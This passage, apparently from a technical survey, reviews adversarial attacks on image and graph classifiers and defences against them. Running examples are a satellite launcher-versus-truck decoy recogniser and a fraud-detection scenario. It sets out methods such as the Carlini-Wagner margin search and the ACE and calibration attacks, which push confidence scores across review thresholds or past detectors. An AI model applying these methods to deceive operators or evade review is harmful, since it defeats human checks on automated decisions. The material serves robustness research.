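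Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis, which they did not test, is that decoys score high because of how a classifier divides up the space of inputs. The classifier assigns every input to a class, so its region for "baseball" is far larger than the part that photographs of baseballs occupy. A picture deep inside that region, far from any boundary, can score high even if it is far from any photograph.

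The search did worst on cats and dogs, which make up many of ImageNet's classes. One explanation is that the network had more training pictures of these animals. Another is that softmax makes a high score hard to get when a class resembles other classes, since a picture that looks like a Japanese spaniel also raises the logits of other spaniels. If the second explanation is right, a recogniser with only the classes "launcher" and "truck" is easy to fool, and adding classes for cranes and pipe carriers would make it harder to fool.

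Two remedies had mixed results. When Nguyen and colleagues added the fooling pictures to LeNet's training data as a separate class and retrained it, the search found new ones that scored 99.99%, and this was still true after 15 rounds. With AlexNet, one round cut the median score from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained AlexNet also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the website into the "fooling" class, so it had learned to spot pictures drawn by that kind of formula. Averaging the scores of three different networks didn't stop the search, which still reached 90% for 231 of the thousand classes.

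Fooling pictures can also work on networks that were not used to make them. When two copies of AlexNet differed only in their random starting weights, 64% of the pictures made for one got the same label from the other, but only about 6% scored above 99% on both. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design, about a fifth of the pictures kept their label. With a thousand classes, two networks would agree by chance about one time in a thousand. An adversary without access to the real recogniser can therefore expect some success with pictures made on a substitute, though fewer will get a very high score.

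### Choosing how confident the error will be

Other searches begin with a real picture and look for the smallest change that alters the answer, which can be tiny. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) gave ImageNet photographs any label they wanted by changing each brightness value by at most one level out of 256. In *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018) simulated radar images of four simple shapes, such as cones and cylinders, and trained a classifier that got 89.6% of them right. The smallest change that altered its answer averaged 2.0% of the image's magnitude (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values). The best of their hardening methods raised this to only 2.2%.

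A search for the smallest change stops as soon as the new class draws level with the old one. At that point the two classes have equal scores, so neither can be above 0.5, and a confidence threshold would remove the picture. Carlini and Wagner added a term that lets the searcher ask for more. Their search makes the following sum as small as possible:

(size of the change)² + c × max(largest other logit − logit of the target class, −κ)

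The constant c sets the weight of the second part, and κ (kappa) is the margin. While another class is ahead, the second part is positive, and the search can improve its result by closing the gap. Once the target class leads, the second part becomes negative, and widening the lead still improves the result until the lead reaches κ. Beyond that, the search can improve the result only by making the change smaller.

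If a class's logit exceeds every other logit by at least κ, its softmax score is at least 1 / (1 + (K − 1) × e^−κ), where K is the number of classes.

| Margin κ | Lowest score, 2 classes | Lowest score, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.691 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.978 |

To get a truck past a 0.95 threshold in a two-class recogniser, the searcher sets κ to about 2.94. The searcher can meet a stricter threshold by raising κ, but this requires a larger change to the picture, and larger changes are easier to notice. Miller and colleagues criticise the common belief that a stronger attack always succeeds more often, since a stronger attack may also be easier to detect.

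A wide margin also makes errors carry over to other networks. Carlini and Wagner trained two digit networks on separate halves of the data and attacked one of them. The share of wrong answers that carried over to the other rose steadily as the required margin κ went from 0 to 20, and then stayed close to 100%. They also tested a network hardened by defensive distillation, which trains the network at a temperature of 100 and then runs it at a temperature of 1. This makes its logits about a hundred times larger and its top score almost exactly 1. Earlier attacks had rarely succeeded against such networks, partly because the computer rounded the remaining scores to zero, which left the search without a gradient to follow. Once κ reached 40, errors from the unprotected network carried over to the hardened one nearly every time.

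### Predictive patterns that people don't use

These searches show that tiny changes can produce high scores, but they don't explain why a network responds to such changes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many of the changes exploit patterns that do predict the class but that people don't notice. Others had attributed the network's response to quirks, such as accidents of a particular training set.

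"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any number computed from a picture, scaled so that its average is zero. Write y = +1 for a launcher and y = −1 for a truck. A feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, so that f tends to be high for launchers and low for trucks. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an adversary has made the worst change to each picture that the perturbation budget allows. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not.

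To find out whether such features exist in real data, they trained networks on pictures with labels that look wrong:

1. Take a training picture, say of a dog, and choose another class, say cat.
2. Alter the picture slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat. To a person it still looks like a dog.
3. Label it "cat" and do the same with the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures only, and test it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

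The new network did far better than chance, which is 10% for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. It should have learned nothing useful if the alterations were meaningless quirks of the first network.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New class fixed by the old one (every dog becomes a cat) | 43.7% | 64.4% |

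The last row is the more striking because the visible shape of a dog always came with the label "cat", so a network that had learned to go by shape would get the test pictures wrong. The networks must have picked up something else in the altered pictures that also occurs in ordinary photographs of cats.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge two qualifications to this result. Gabriel Goh found that a little visible information leaks into the random version, enough to give a small amount of accuracy. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial pictures that don't fool other networks and that a new network can't learn from. Non-robust features therefore explain many adversarial inputs, but some are quirks of a particular network.

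Attacks carry over between networks partly because networks trained on similar data tend to find the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues used one network to alter pictures, then trained five network designs on them. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial pictures made with the first network. Shared patterns may also be why a stand-in network worked so well for Zhang and colleagues.

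A simple model, adapted from one that Ilyas and colleagues analyse, shows how a small change can move a score a long way. Suppose a recogniser uses two measurements, shape and texture, and launchers and trucks are equally common. Shape averages +1 for launchers and −1 for trucks, with a variance of 1. Texture averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but it varies much less, with a variance of 0.004. If the two measurements vary independently and follow bell curves, each adds 2 × launcher mean × measurement / variance to the log-odds of launcher over truck.

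- Typical truck: −2 from shape and −5 from texture, for a lead of −7 and a launcher score of 0.001.
- The same truck with its texture changed by 0.2: −2 from shape and +5 from texture, for a lead of +3 and a launcher score of 0.953.

To gain as much from shape alone, the adversary would have to change it by 5, which is 25 times as far. The recogniser in this model uses the exact probabilities, so it is perfectly calibrated on ordinary vehicles and gives texture the right weight for them. The 0.953 is wrong only because the adversary has broken the link between texture and type of vehicle.

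Ilyas and colleagues show that training such a model against small changes makes it treat the consistent measurement as noisier than it is. The model then relies less on texture, which can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs, but a high score becomes harder to fake without changing what people can see. *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic* (2018) describes an experiment in which paid workers labelled adversarial versions of test pictures. The workers still gave the original labels to pictures made by attacking an unprotected network. When the attack was on the hardened network, the high-confidence alterations changed the workers' labels too, so some of those high scores were no longer mistakes.

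### When the object changes and the score doesn't

A network can also err by ignoring something that matters. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call this excessive invariance. Let D(x) be the classifier's answer and o(x) the true class, as a competent person would judge it. In the attacks that make tiny changes, the answer changes while the true class stays the same. In an invariance attack, it is the other way round:

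D(x′) = D(x), but o(x′) ≠ o(x)

The same decoy can fit either description, depending on the starting point. Adding a drainpipe to the back of an ordinary truck raises its launcher score. Compared with a real launcher, the same truck lacks nearly everything that makes a launcher, yet it keeps a launcher's score. Only the second description fits a plywood launcher.

To see what a classifier ignores, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards. It turns a picture into an equally long list of numbers, uses the first thousand as the logits for ImageNet's classes, and leaves the rest unused. Its error rate of 29.5% was similar to that of well-known networks of the time. They then combined the logits from one picture with the unused numbers from another and ran the network backwards to get a new picture. It looked like the second picture but had exactly the first one's logits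 for all thousand classes. They could combine almost any content with any set of logits this way. Ordinary networks can't run backwards, but the researchers used a search to find pictures with nearly matching logits for one of them, so the problem isn't limited to their design.

High accuracy does not protect a classifier from decoys. In a simpler test, the network had to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 10, in 100 dimensions. It classified every test point correctly, but Jacobsen and colleagues could still move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer.

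Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the usual training loss, the negative log-likelihood described in the previous section. This loss rewards a network for using enough information to tell the classes apart in the training data, but not for using more. Suppose every launcher in the training pictures has a tube and no truck does. A recogniser that looks only for a tube will then have a low loss, excellent accuracy and good calibration, but it will give a drainpipe a launcher's score. Unlike the hidden texture in the earlier model, the tube is a feature an analyst would look for too, but the analyst would also check the chassis and the crew's equipment. They propose a loss that penalises a network when its unused numbers still reveal the class, which pushes more of the evidence into the logits. Their proof that this works assumes that the unused numbers don't become more informative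 under attack.

Hardening a network against tiny changes can make this problem worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that networks trained to ignore every change within a perturbation budget were more vulnerable than unprotected ones to invariance attacks, which change the true class but not the network's output. This held even when the attacks stayed within the budget, because changes that small can sometimes alter the true class. In a coarse satellite image, for example, a launch tube may be only a few pixels wide. If the budget is large enough to paint out those pixels, training teaches the recogniser to give a launcher and a bare truck the same score.

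## Attacks that change the confidence and leave the answer alone

Suppose the recogniser labels a truck "launcher" with a confidence of 0.60. The error does little harm if the analyst opens only pictures that score above 0.95. An adversary who alters the picture until it scores 0.97 gets the analyst to open it without changing the label. The same method can hide a real launcher by lowering its score from 0.97 to 0.60 while the label stays "launcher".

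Accuracy can't reveal either change, because it depends only on which class has the highest score. An operator who checks the recogniser's answers against the truth every month will find the same error rate with or without the attack.

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) introduced attacks that change a classifier's confidence but not its answer in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, with a method called Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE). They imagine a lender that grants loans only to applicants whom its model approves with high confidence. Someone who wants to ruin the lender could make the model approve more people who will default, but the lender would see the model's error rate rise. Raising the model's confidence in defaulters it already approves by mistake could get them loans without changing the error rate. This also takes smaller changes to the inputs than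 an ordinary attack, since no input has to cross the boundary between two classes.

ACE alters one picture at a time:

1. Work out, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the score of the class that the network has chosen.
2. If the network's answer is right, change every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that lowers the score. If the answer is wrong, change every pixel in the direction that raises it.
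3. If the answer changes, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times. If nothing works, leave the picture as it was.

An adversary who has the weights can do step 1 on the network itself. For the black-box version, Galil and El-Yaniv used ten substitute networks and only the labels from the real one. Their attack left the accuracy of one target, the common 50-layer image network ResNet-50, unchanged at 76.01% on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They measured the damage by supposing that a user keeps only answers above some confidence cut-off, then averaging the error rate of those answers over every possible cut-off. That average rose from 7.0% to 43.7%, although no brightness value changed by much more than one level out of 256.

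The white-box version did more damage. After the attack, the most confident fifth of the answers from another network, EfficientNet, were almost all wrong. EfficientNet gets about 22% of the photographs wrong, so nearly all of its errors were now among its most confident answers. In one example, it was more confident that a pair of binoculars was a tank than that a real tank was one.

### Four attacks and a limit on the damage

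Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, measured how far attacks of this kind can raise ECE. In all four of their attacks, the class that the network chose for the original picture must keep the highest score.

- The underconfidence attack makes p_k − (highest other score) as small as possible, so that the chosen class barely leads its closest rival.
- The overconfidence attack makes 1 − p_k as small as possible, which pushes the score towards 1.
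- The maximum miscalibration attack lowers the score when the answer is right and raises it when the answer is wrong, which requires knowing the true label.
- The random confidence attack picks a target between 1/K and 1 at random for each picture and moves p_k towards it.

The black-box version changes a random square patch of the picture and reads the new scores. It keeps the change only if the chosen quantity got smaller and the answer stayed the same. Then it tries another patch.

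There is a limit to how high ECE can go. Since errors within a bin can only cancel, ECE can't exceed the average gap between each answer's confidence and its outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A wrong answer contributes a gap of at most 1. A right answer contributes at most 1 − 1/K, because the highest of K scores that sum to 1 can't be below 1/K. If a share q of the answers is right, then

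ECE ≤ q × (1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q/K

An attack reaches this limit if it raises the confidence of every wrong answer to 1 and lowers that of every right answer to 1/K. The launcher recogniser misses 50 launchers and flags 50 trucks among its 6,000 test vehicles, so its accuracy is 0.983 and, with two classes, its limit is about 0.51. A network with 88.1% accuracy on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 has a limit of 0.991.

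Obadinma and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 network on 500 test pictures. They allowed each brightness value to change by up to about 13 levels out of 256.

| Attack | ECE | Average confidence | Median number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.916 | – |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.465 | 43 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.996 | 1 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.502 | 42 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.514 | 43 |

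The accuracy stayed at 88.1% throughout. A vision transformer's ECE also rose under maximum miscalibration, from 0.064 to 0.616. On a set of German traffic signs, the ResNet's ECE rose from 0.019 to 0.419.

These figures are well short of the limit, a gap Obadinma and colleagues attribute to stopping the search after 1,000 steps. The underconfidence objective is probably another cause, because it is satisfied once two classes tie. They can tie at 0.49 each, far above the 0.01 that a hundred-class network would need to reach the limit.

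Lowering a score is easier than raising it. For pictures that started near 0.90, lowering the score by ten points took a median of about 6 queries, while pushing it towards 1 took 31. The softmax formula may explain part of the difference. In a two-class network, going from 0.90 to 0.80 requires reducing the gap between the logits by 0.8, while going from 0.90 to 0.99 requires increasing it by 2.4.

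### Why a small rise in ECE can be dangerous

The overconfidence attack looks mild in the table because the network is accurate. When every score is close to 1, all the answers fall into one bin, and the ECE is the error rate, 1 − q. This predicts an ECE of 0.119 for the CIFAR-100 network and 0.028 for the traffic signs, close to the measured 0.124 and 0.029. The attack improved the vision transformer's ECE on CIFAR-100, from 0.064 to 0.043, because that network had been underconfident.

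These attacks can still do serious harm when someone acts on a confidence threshold. Suppose a well-calibrated recogniser gives 1,000 answers: 900 with a confidence of 0.99, of which 9 are wrong, and 100 with a confidence of 0.79, of which 21 are wrong. Software that acts on anything above 0.95 and passes the rest to an analyst lets 9 errors through. After an overconfidence attack, all 1,000 answers score close to 1, so all 30 errors get through without review. ECE rises from 0 to only 0.03, a value most people would consider good.

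The adversary can get the same 30 errors through by altering only the 21 misclassified pictures in the second group to raise their scores. The ECE is then about 0.04.

### Whether detectors notice

Some defenders run a separate program to detect altered pictures. Obadinma and colleagues tested three such detectors on the ResNet. The first examines how an input's neighbours are spaced in the network's internal layers, the second measures how far the input's internal values lie from those of the nearest class, and the third examines the input's mix of coarse and fine patterns. The table shows how often each detector rates an altered CIFAR-100 picture as more suspicious than an unaltered one, so 50% is no better than chance.

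| Detector | Ordinary attack (changes the answer) | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour spacing | 90.1% | 54.2% | 63.9% | 54.5% |
| Distance from class | 99.8% | 90.2% | 78.1% | 89.4% |
| Pattern frequencies | 100% | 70.5% | 52.3% | 71.6% |

These results are for the black-box attacks. The white-box versions were often easier to detect, and the three detectors scored between 87% and 99% against them on traffic signs.

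All three detectors work on one picture at a time, but an operator could also monitor the scores across many pictures. Maximum miscalibration cut the average confidence from 0.916 to 0.502, a drop the operator could notice without any labels. The overconfidence attack is harder to spot this way, and an adversary who alters only a few pictures would hardly change the average.

### Recalibration and other defences

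Obadinma and colleagues then tried a range of defences against maximum miscalibration. In the table below, adversarial training means training a network on correctly labelled pictures that an attack has altered.

| Defence (CIFAR-100) | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
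| Adversarial training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Misleading the search | 88.0% | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on ordinary pictures, as it usually does, but did not help on attacked ones. It fits a single number to unaltered pictures, so it can't correct the scores an attack has raised differently from those it has lowered.

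The defence that misleads the search slightly alters the network's outputs, so an adversary who relies on the scores searches in the wrong direction. There is little reason to expect it to stop an adversary who works out the input changes on a substitute network.

Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed, moves all scores into the top of the range, above roughly 0.73 or 0.80 depending on the settings. It lowers ECE because the network is right 88% of the time, so a high score for everything is about right on average. This resembles the program that always answers "truck, 0.833". Compression scaling largely keeps the order of the scores, so a wrong answer that the attack pushed above the right ones will tend to stay there. Its designers expect few wrong answers to be pushed that high, because raising scores is slow. They also chose the settings that gave the smallest error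 after the attack, which makes the result look better than it should.

### Whether adversarial training improves calibration

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a network harder to fool, but the best evidence on ordinary pictures suggests that it makes the scores less reliable. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) trained networks with and without it. The paper is mainly about proofs that limit the damage from attacks, but they first ran four attacks that keep the answer fixed. The table gives the calibration error in percent, measured over bins with equal numbers of answers, without an attack and under the worst of the four.

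| Data and training | No attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 3.70 | 47.23 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 9.03 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 3.06 | 18.79 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 20.69 | 25.59 |

The attack budget was 2 brightness levels for ImageNet and 8 for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, adversarial training more than doubled the error on ordinary pictures but prevented most of the damage from attacks. The attack that raised the ordinary network's error to 47.23 raised the adversarially trained network's error to only 11.62, and the 13.54 comes from a different attack. On CIFAR-10 the tradeoff was much worse, because the adversarially trained network had a larger error with no attack than the ordinary network had under the worst attack.

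The hardened networks were mostly underconfident. An attack that only raised the score of the chosen class cut the ImageNet network's calibration error from 9.03 to 0.91, which could happen only if its scores had been too low. For someone who acts on high scores, underconfidence is less dangerous than overconfidence, because fewer answers cross the threshold and those that do are right more often than their scores imply. Temperature scaling might correct much of this error on ordinary pictures.

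Obadinma and colleagues report more favourable results. Their lighter form of adversarial training gave an ECE of 0.035 on ordinary CIFAR-100 pictures, slightly better than the undefended network's 0.052, though accuracy fell by nine points. On traffic signs, accuracy fell by only one point, and the training left the ordinary ECE at 0.017 and reduced the ECE after the attack from 0.419 to 0.160. However, three networks from a public ranking of attack-resistant models had an ECE of 0.137 to 0.190 before any attack and 0.209 to 0.248 after it, with an accuracy of only 62% to 69%. Galil and El-Yaniv report that standard adversarial training gave no significant protection against ACE.

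In most of these experiments, adversarial training made confidence scores harder for an attack to change. How well calibrated the scores were before an attack depended on the data and the strength of the training, so an operator who uses an adversarially trained network has to measure its calibration separately.

### Attacks on networks of accounts

The same attack works on data other than pictures. A graph neural network classifies linked items, such as bank accounts joined by payments, and uses each item's neighbours as evidence. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fraudster who adds links to both honest and fraudulent accounts. The system still labels the fraudster's account fraudulent, but its confidence drops from 99% to 60%, so the account is queued for manual review instead of being blocked automatically.

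Links are harder to work with than pixels because the adversary can only add or remove a whole link, and a single one may change the answer. Dang and colleagues therefore favour links that are unlikely to change the answer, and if it does change, their search tries to restore it. They also replace the underconfidence objective of Obadinma and colleagues, which a tie between two classes can satisfy, with one that spreads the score evenly over all the classes.

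The damage was smaller than with images. On PubMed, a standard dataset of linked medical papers, the attack raised the ECE of a network with temperature scaling from 0.055 to 0.135. A calibration method that adjusts the weights of the links held up better, reaching 0.065. In a test on 100 targets, the attack lowered confidence by 0.36 on average, but adding and removing links at random lowered it by 0.24, which means much of the effect doesn't depend on choosing the links carefully.

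Dang and colleagues also argue that more accurate networks are more vulnerable. This is true for underconfidence attacks, where the worst case is q − 1/K. Their formula for the worst case under overconfidence attacks also rises with accuracy, but it uses a class-by-class version of ECE and predicts values above one half for any accurate network with three or more classes. The values they measured under that attack were all below 0.09. With the usual top-label ECE, the worst case for overconfidence is 1 − q, which falls as accuracy rises.

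### How realistic the attacks are

The image experiments all change pixels digitally. An attacker could do this by uploading a file to an online service or breaking into the system that delivers the images. A crew making decoys from paint and plywood can't set individual pixels in a satellite photograph, and an intruder who could alter the photographs might replace them instead.

The black-box attacks of Obadinma and colleagues also require the classifier's scores, about 42 times per picture, and a military recogniser would not normally provide them to the other side. The adversary can avoid this by making the pictures on a substitute network, but the attack is then less effective. Pictures made on a vision transformer to cause underconfidence raised the ResNet's ECE from 0.051 to 0.104 or 0.196, depending on the method, compared with 0.540 for pictures made on the ResNet itself.

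ACE requires the true label, which Galil and El-Yaniv list as a weakness for large-scale attacks. But the maker of a decoy already knows that the object is a truck, and someone attacking the lender doesn't need the true label because they can raise the confidence of every approval.

The largest ECE figures apply only when the adversary alters every input. A fraudster controls one account and a launcher crew controls a few vehicles, so their effect on any average is tiny. They care about whether one score crosses a threshold, and Obadinma and colleagues show that this can take very few queries when the score is already close.

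Leaving the answer unchanged helps an attacker only if someone checks the answers. A lender eventually learns who defaulted, so a rise in its classifier's error rate could expose an attack. With satellite pictures there may be no such check, in which case the attacker loses nothing by changing the label as well. By contrast, Emde and colleagues describe an adversary who wants the operator to notice. If the operator monitors calibration and withdraws any system whose calibration error jumps, the adversary can get a working classifier switched off by attacking its confidence scores.

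## Declining to answer when the input looks wrong

Software abstains when it acts only on answers above 0.95 confidence and passes the rest to an analyst. It may abstain because a picture is ambiguous, such as a blurred vehicle that could be a launcher or a truck, or because the picture is unlike anything in the training data, such as one of a bird. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) calls these policies ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. A low confidence score is a reasonable sign of ambiguity but a less reliable sign of novelty, because a network can give high scores to inputs far from its training data.

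### When declining costs less than answering

Chow's rule, which dates from 1970, weighs the cost of a mistake against the cost of declining. Set the cost of a wrong answer to 1 and the cost of declining to c, and let a right answer cost nothing. If the likeliest class has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the classifier should answer only if

p > 1 − c

Suppose a wrong label wastes 20 minutes of an analyst's time and a review takes 1 minute. Then c = 1/20 = 0.05, and the recogniser should answer only when p is above 0.95. If a review takes 4 minutes, c rises to 0.2 and the threshold falls to 0.80. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the rule doesn't require the exact value of p, only whether it is above the threshold. With two classes, p can't be below 0.5, so declining saves no time if a review takes at least half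 as long as an error wastes.

Mistakes are rarely all equally bad. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) sets out a more general form of the rule, which is to decline whenever the expected loss from answering is at least the loss from declining. Suppose the loss is 10 for a false alarm, 50 for a missed launcher and 1 for a review, and let p now be the probability that the vehicle is a launcher.

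- Answering "launcher" costs 10 × (1 − p), which is below 1 when p is above 0.90.
- Answering "truck" costs 50 × p, which is below 1 when p is below 0.02.

The analyst reviews every vehicle with a launcher probability between 0.02 and 0.90. A vehicle that scores "truck, 0.91" has a launcher probability of 0.09, so calling it a truck has an expected loss of 4.5, more than four times the loss from a review. A single threshold of 0.90 on the confidence score would have accepted the truck label without review.

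Chow's rule uses true probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The overconfident recogniser, for example, was right only 85% of the time at 0.95 confidence. If an error costs 10 and a review costs 1, the threshold is 0.90, so the recogniser answers at an average cost of 1.5 per picture, when declining would have cost 1. Temperature scaling lowered that 0.95 to 0.855, below the threshold, so calibration would have prevented the loss.

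### Risk and coverage

Operators often don't know how much harm errors do, but they can still decide how many inputs the classifier should answer. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A risk-coverage curve plots the selective risk at each level of coverage as the confidence threshold for answering is lowered. An operator can fix the coverage and look for the lowest risk, or fix the risk and look for the highest coverage. According to *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (2025), Geifman and El-Yaniv showed how to choose a softmax threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen level with high probability. Such guarantees assume that future inputs come from the same population as the data used to choose the threshold.

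The table applies this to the recogniser that gave 900 answers at 0.99 confidence and 100 at 0.79. It shows the results before and after an adversary raises the confidence of the 21 wrong answers in the second group to 0.99.

| Answers accepted | Coverage | Wrong answers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95, before the attack | 90.0% | 9 | 1.0% |
| Above 0.95, after the attack | 92.1% | 30 | 3.3% |
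| All | 100% | 30 | 3.0% |

Before the attack, abstention cuts the error rate by two thirds. After the attack, abstention is slightly worse than answering everything, because the recogniser correctly identified all 79 pictures that go to the analyst.

### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

The simplest test for unfamiliar inputs uses the confidence score itself, which this literature calls the maximum softmax probability. A low score counts as a sign of unfamiliarity. Softmax discards the overall size of the logits, however, and the energy score retains it:

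energy = −log(exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Lower energy means a more familiar input. The logits 5, 2 and 0 have an energy of −5.05, while −3, −6 and −8 have an energy of 2.95, although both sets give a softmax score of 0.947. Energy therefore separates a picture with one strong logit from one with only weak logits. It doesn't help if the largest logit grows with distance from the training data, as it can in the networks that Hein and colleagues studied.

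Another option is to measure distance in feature space, usually with the numbers the network computes just before its logits. Each class has an average of these numbers over its training pictures. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new picture is from the nearest class average, relative to how much the training pictures vary in that direction. If one feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations away. With many features, the distance also accounts for those that tend to rise and fall together.

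Researchers usually compare such scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar picture is scored as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The "far" unfamiliar pictures were house numbers, which look very different from the training data. The "near" ones came from CIFAR-100, which shows other everyday objects in the same style.

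| Score | Far (house numbers) | Near (CIFAR-100) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Energy | 0.889 | 0.853 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.889 | 0.801 |

Neither of the more elaborate scores beat softmax in these tests. The near column is again the better guide to performance on decoys. An AUROC of 0.85 means that the score ranks about one in seven pairs of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the wrong order.

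Some methods look at many layers of the network instead of one. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, build their score as follows:

1. For each chosen layer, compress the layer's input to a short list of numbers.
2. Group the lists from the training pictures into clusters, and count how often each class occurs in each cluster.
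3. For a new picture, use its clusters to estimate the class probabilities at each layer, and stack the estimates into a map of classes against layers.
4. Compare this map with the typical map of the class that the network has chosen, which comes from training pictures that the network classified correctly and with high confidence. The closer the match, the higher the score.

A picture whose early layers suggest a crane and whose last layer suggests a launcher would get a low score. Capelli and colleagues tested the convolutional network VGG16 and a vision transformer, both fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 pictures, which were unfamiliar in the previous table, are therefore the familiar ones here, and the unfamiliar ones are photographs of places and house numbers. The table gives the AUROC.

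| Score | VGG16: places | VGG16: house numbers | Transformer: places | Transformer: house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer score | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Agreement after filtering the picture | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Multi-layer distance, fitted on the same unfamiliar pictures | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Multi-layer distance, fitted on the other unfamiliar set | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

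The abstract claims performance beyond the state of the art, but these results are more mixed. The multi-layer score is clearly better than softmax in only one column. The distance method, which needs examples of unfamiliar pictures to combine its layers, did best when those examples were the same kind of picture as the ones it was tested on. When the transformer version used house numbers as its examples instead, its AUROC on places was 0.03, meaning that it rated the unfamiliar picture as the more familiar one in 97% of pairs.

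Softmax also did better at catching ordinary mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.87 on VGG16 and 0.90 on the transformer, compared with 0.83 and 0.87 for the multi-layer score. Even so, with thresholds set to keep 95% of the right answers, softmax let through 65% of the wrong ones on VGG16 and 57% on the transformer, while the multi-layer score let through 63% and 55%.

### Whether agreement under small changes adds anything

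One check is to alter a picture in ways that shouldn't affect its label and see whether the classifier's answer changes. Kalita and Singh rotated each picture by two degrees, brightened it, raised its contrast, blurred it, added noise and compressed it. They combined the share of altered versions that kept the original label with the average change in confidence.

They also proved why agreement may tell an operator little. Suppose the logits are 5 for launcher, 2 for truck and 0 for bus. The answer changes to truck only if the gap between launcher and truck shrinks by at least 3. Whether that happens depends on the size of the gap, which is already known from the original output, and on how far the logits move. Agreement therefore adds information only if the logits move differently for right and wrong answers with the same original logits. Kalita and Singh grouped pictures with similar gaps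 and found that the amount of movement separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.515.

In the 16 setups that added a new last layer to a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the agreement score detected mistakes with an AUROC of 0.819. The maximum softmax probability reached 0.876, and the agreement check took 8 to 15 times as long. Averaging the scores over several versions of a picture worked better than checking whether they agree. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the averaged confidence reached 0.939, compared with 0.920 for the plain softmax score.

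Agreement did help when something had distorted the confidence. On pictures with added noise, its AUROC for detecting mistakes was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the logit gap's. Blurring removes some of the noise, so an answer that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. But a rule that combined agreement with confidence needed labelled noisy pictures. When the researchers fitted the rule on other kinds of damage, it gained only 0.002 on noise.

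The largest gain was on adversarial pictures. When the attack changed pixels by up to 2 brightness levels out of 256, the AUROC for telling attacked pictures from ordinary ones was 0.83 using agreement and 0.37 using softmax confidence. At 8 levels, it was 0.73 using agreement and 0.02 using softmax confidence. Softmax confidence did worse than chance because the attack made the classifier more confident in its wrong answers than it was in its right answers on ordinary pictures. The attack was not designed to defeat the agreement check.

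### When the adversary knows the detector

A detector's performance depends heavily on the attack. Capelli and colleagues used four standard attacks. Two stop soon after the classifier's answer changes, and two push the wrong class to a high score. Softmax detected the first pair with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.96 and the second pair with 0.50 to 0.56, which is about chance. The multi-layer score reached 0.78 to 0.87 on the second pair. None of the four attacks was designed to evade the multi-layer score, so these figures don't show what an attacker who knew about it could do.

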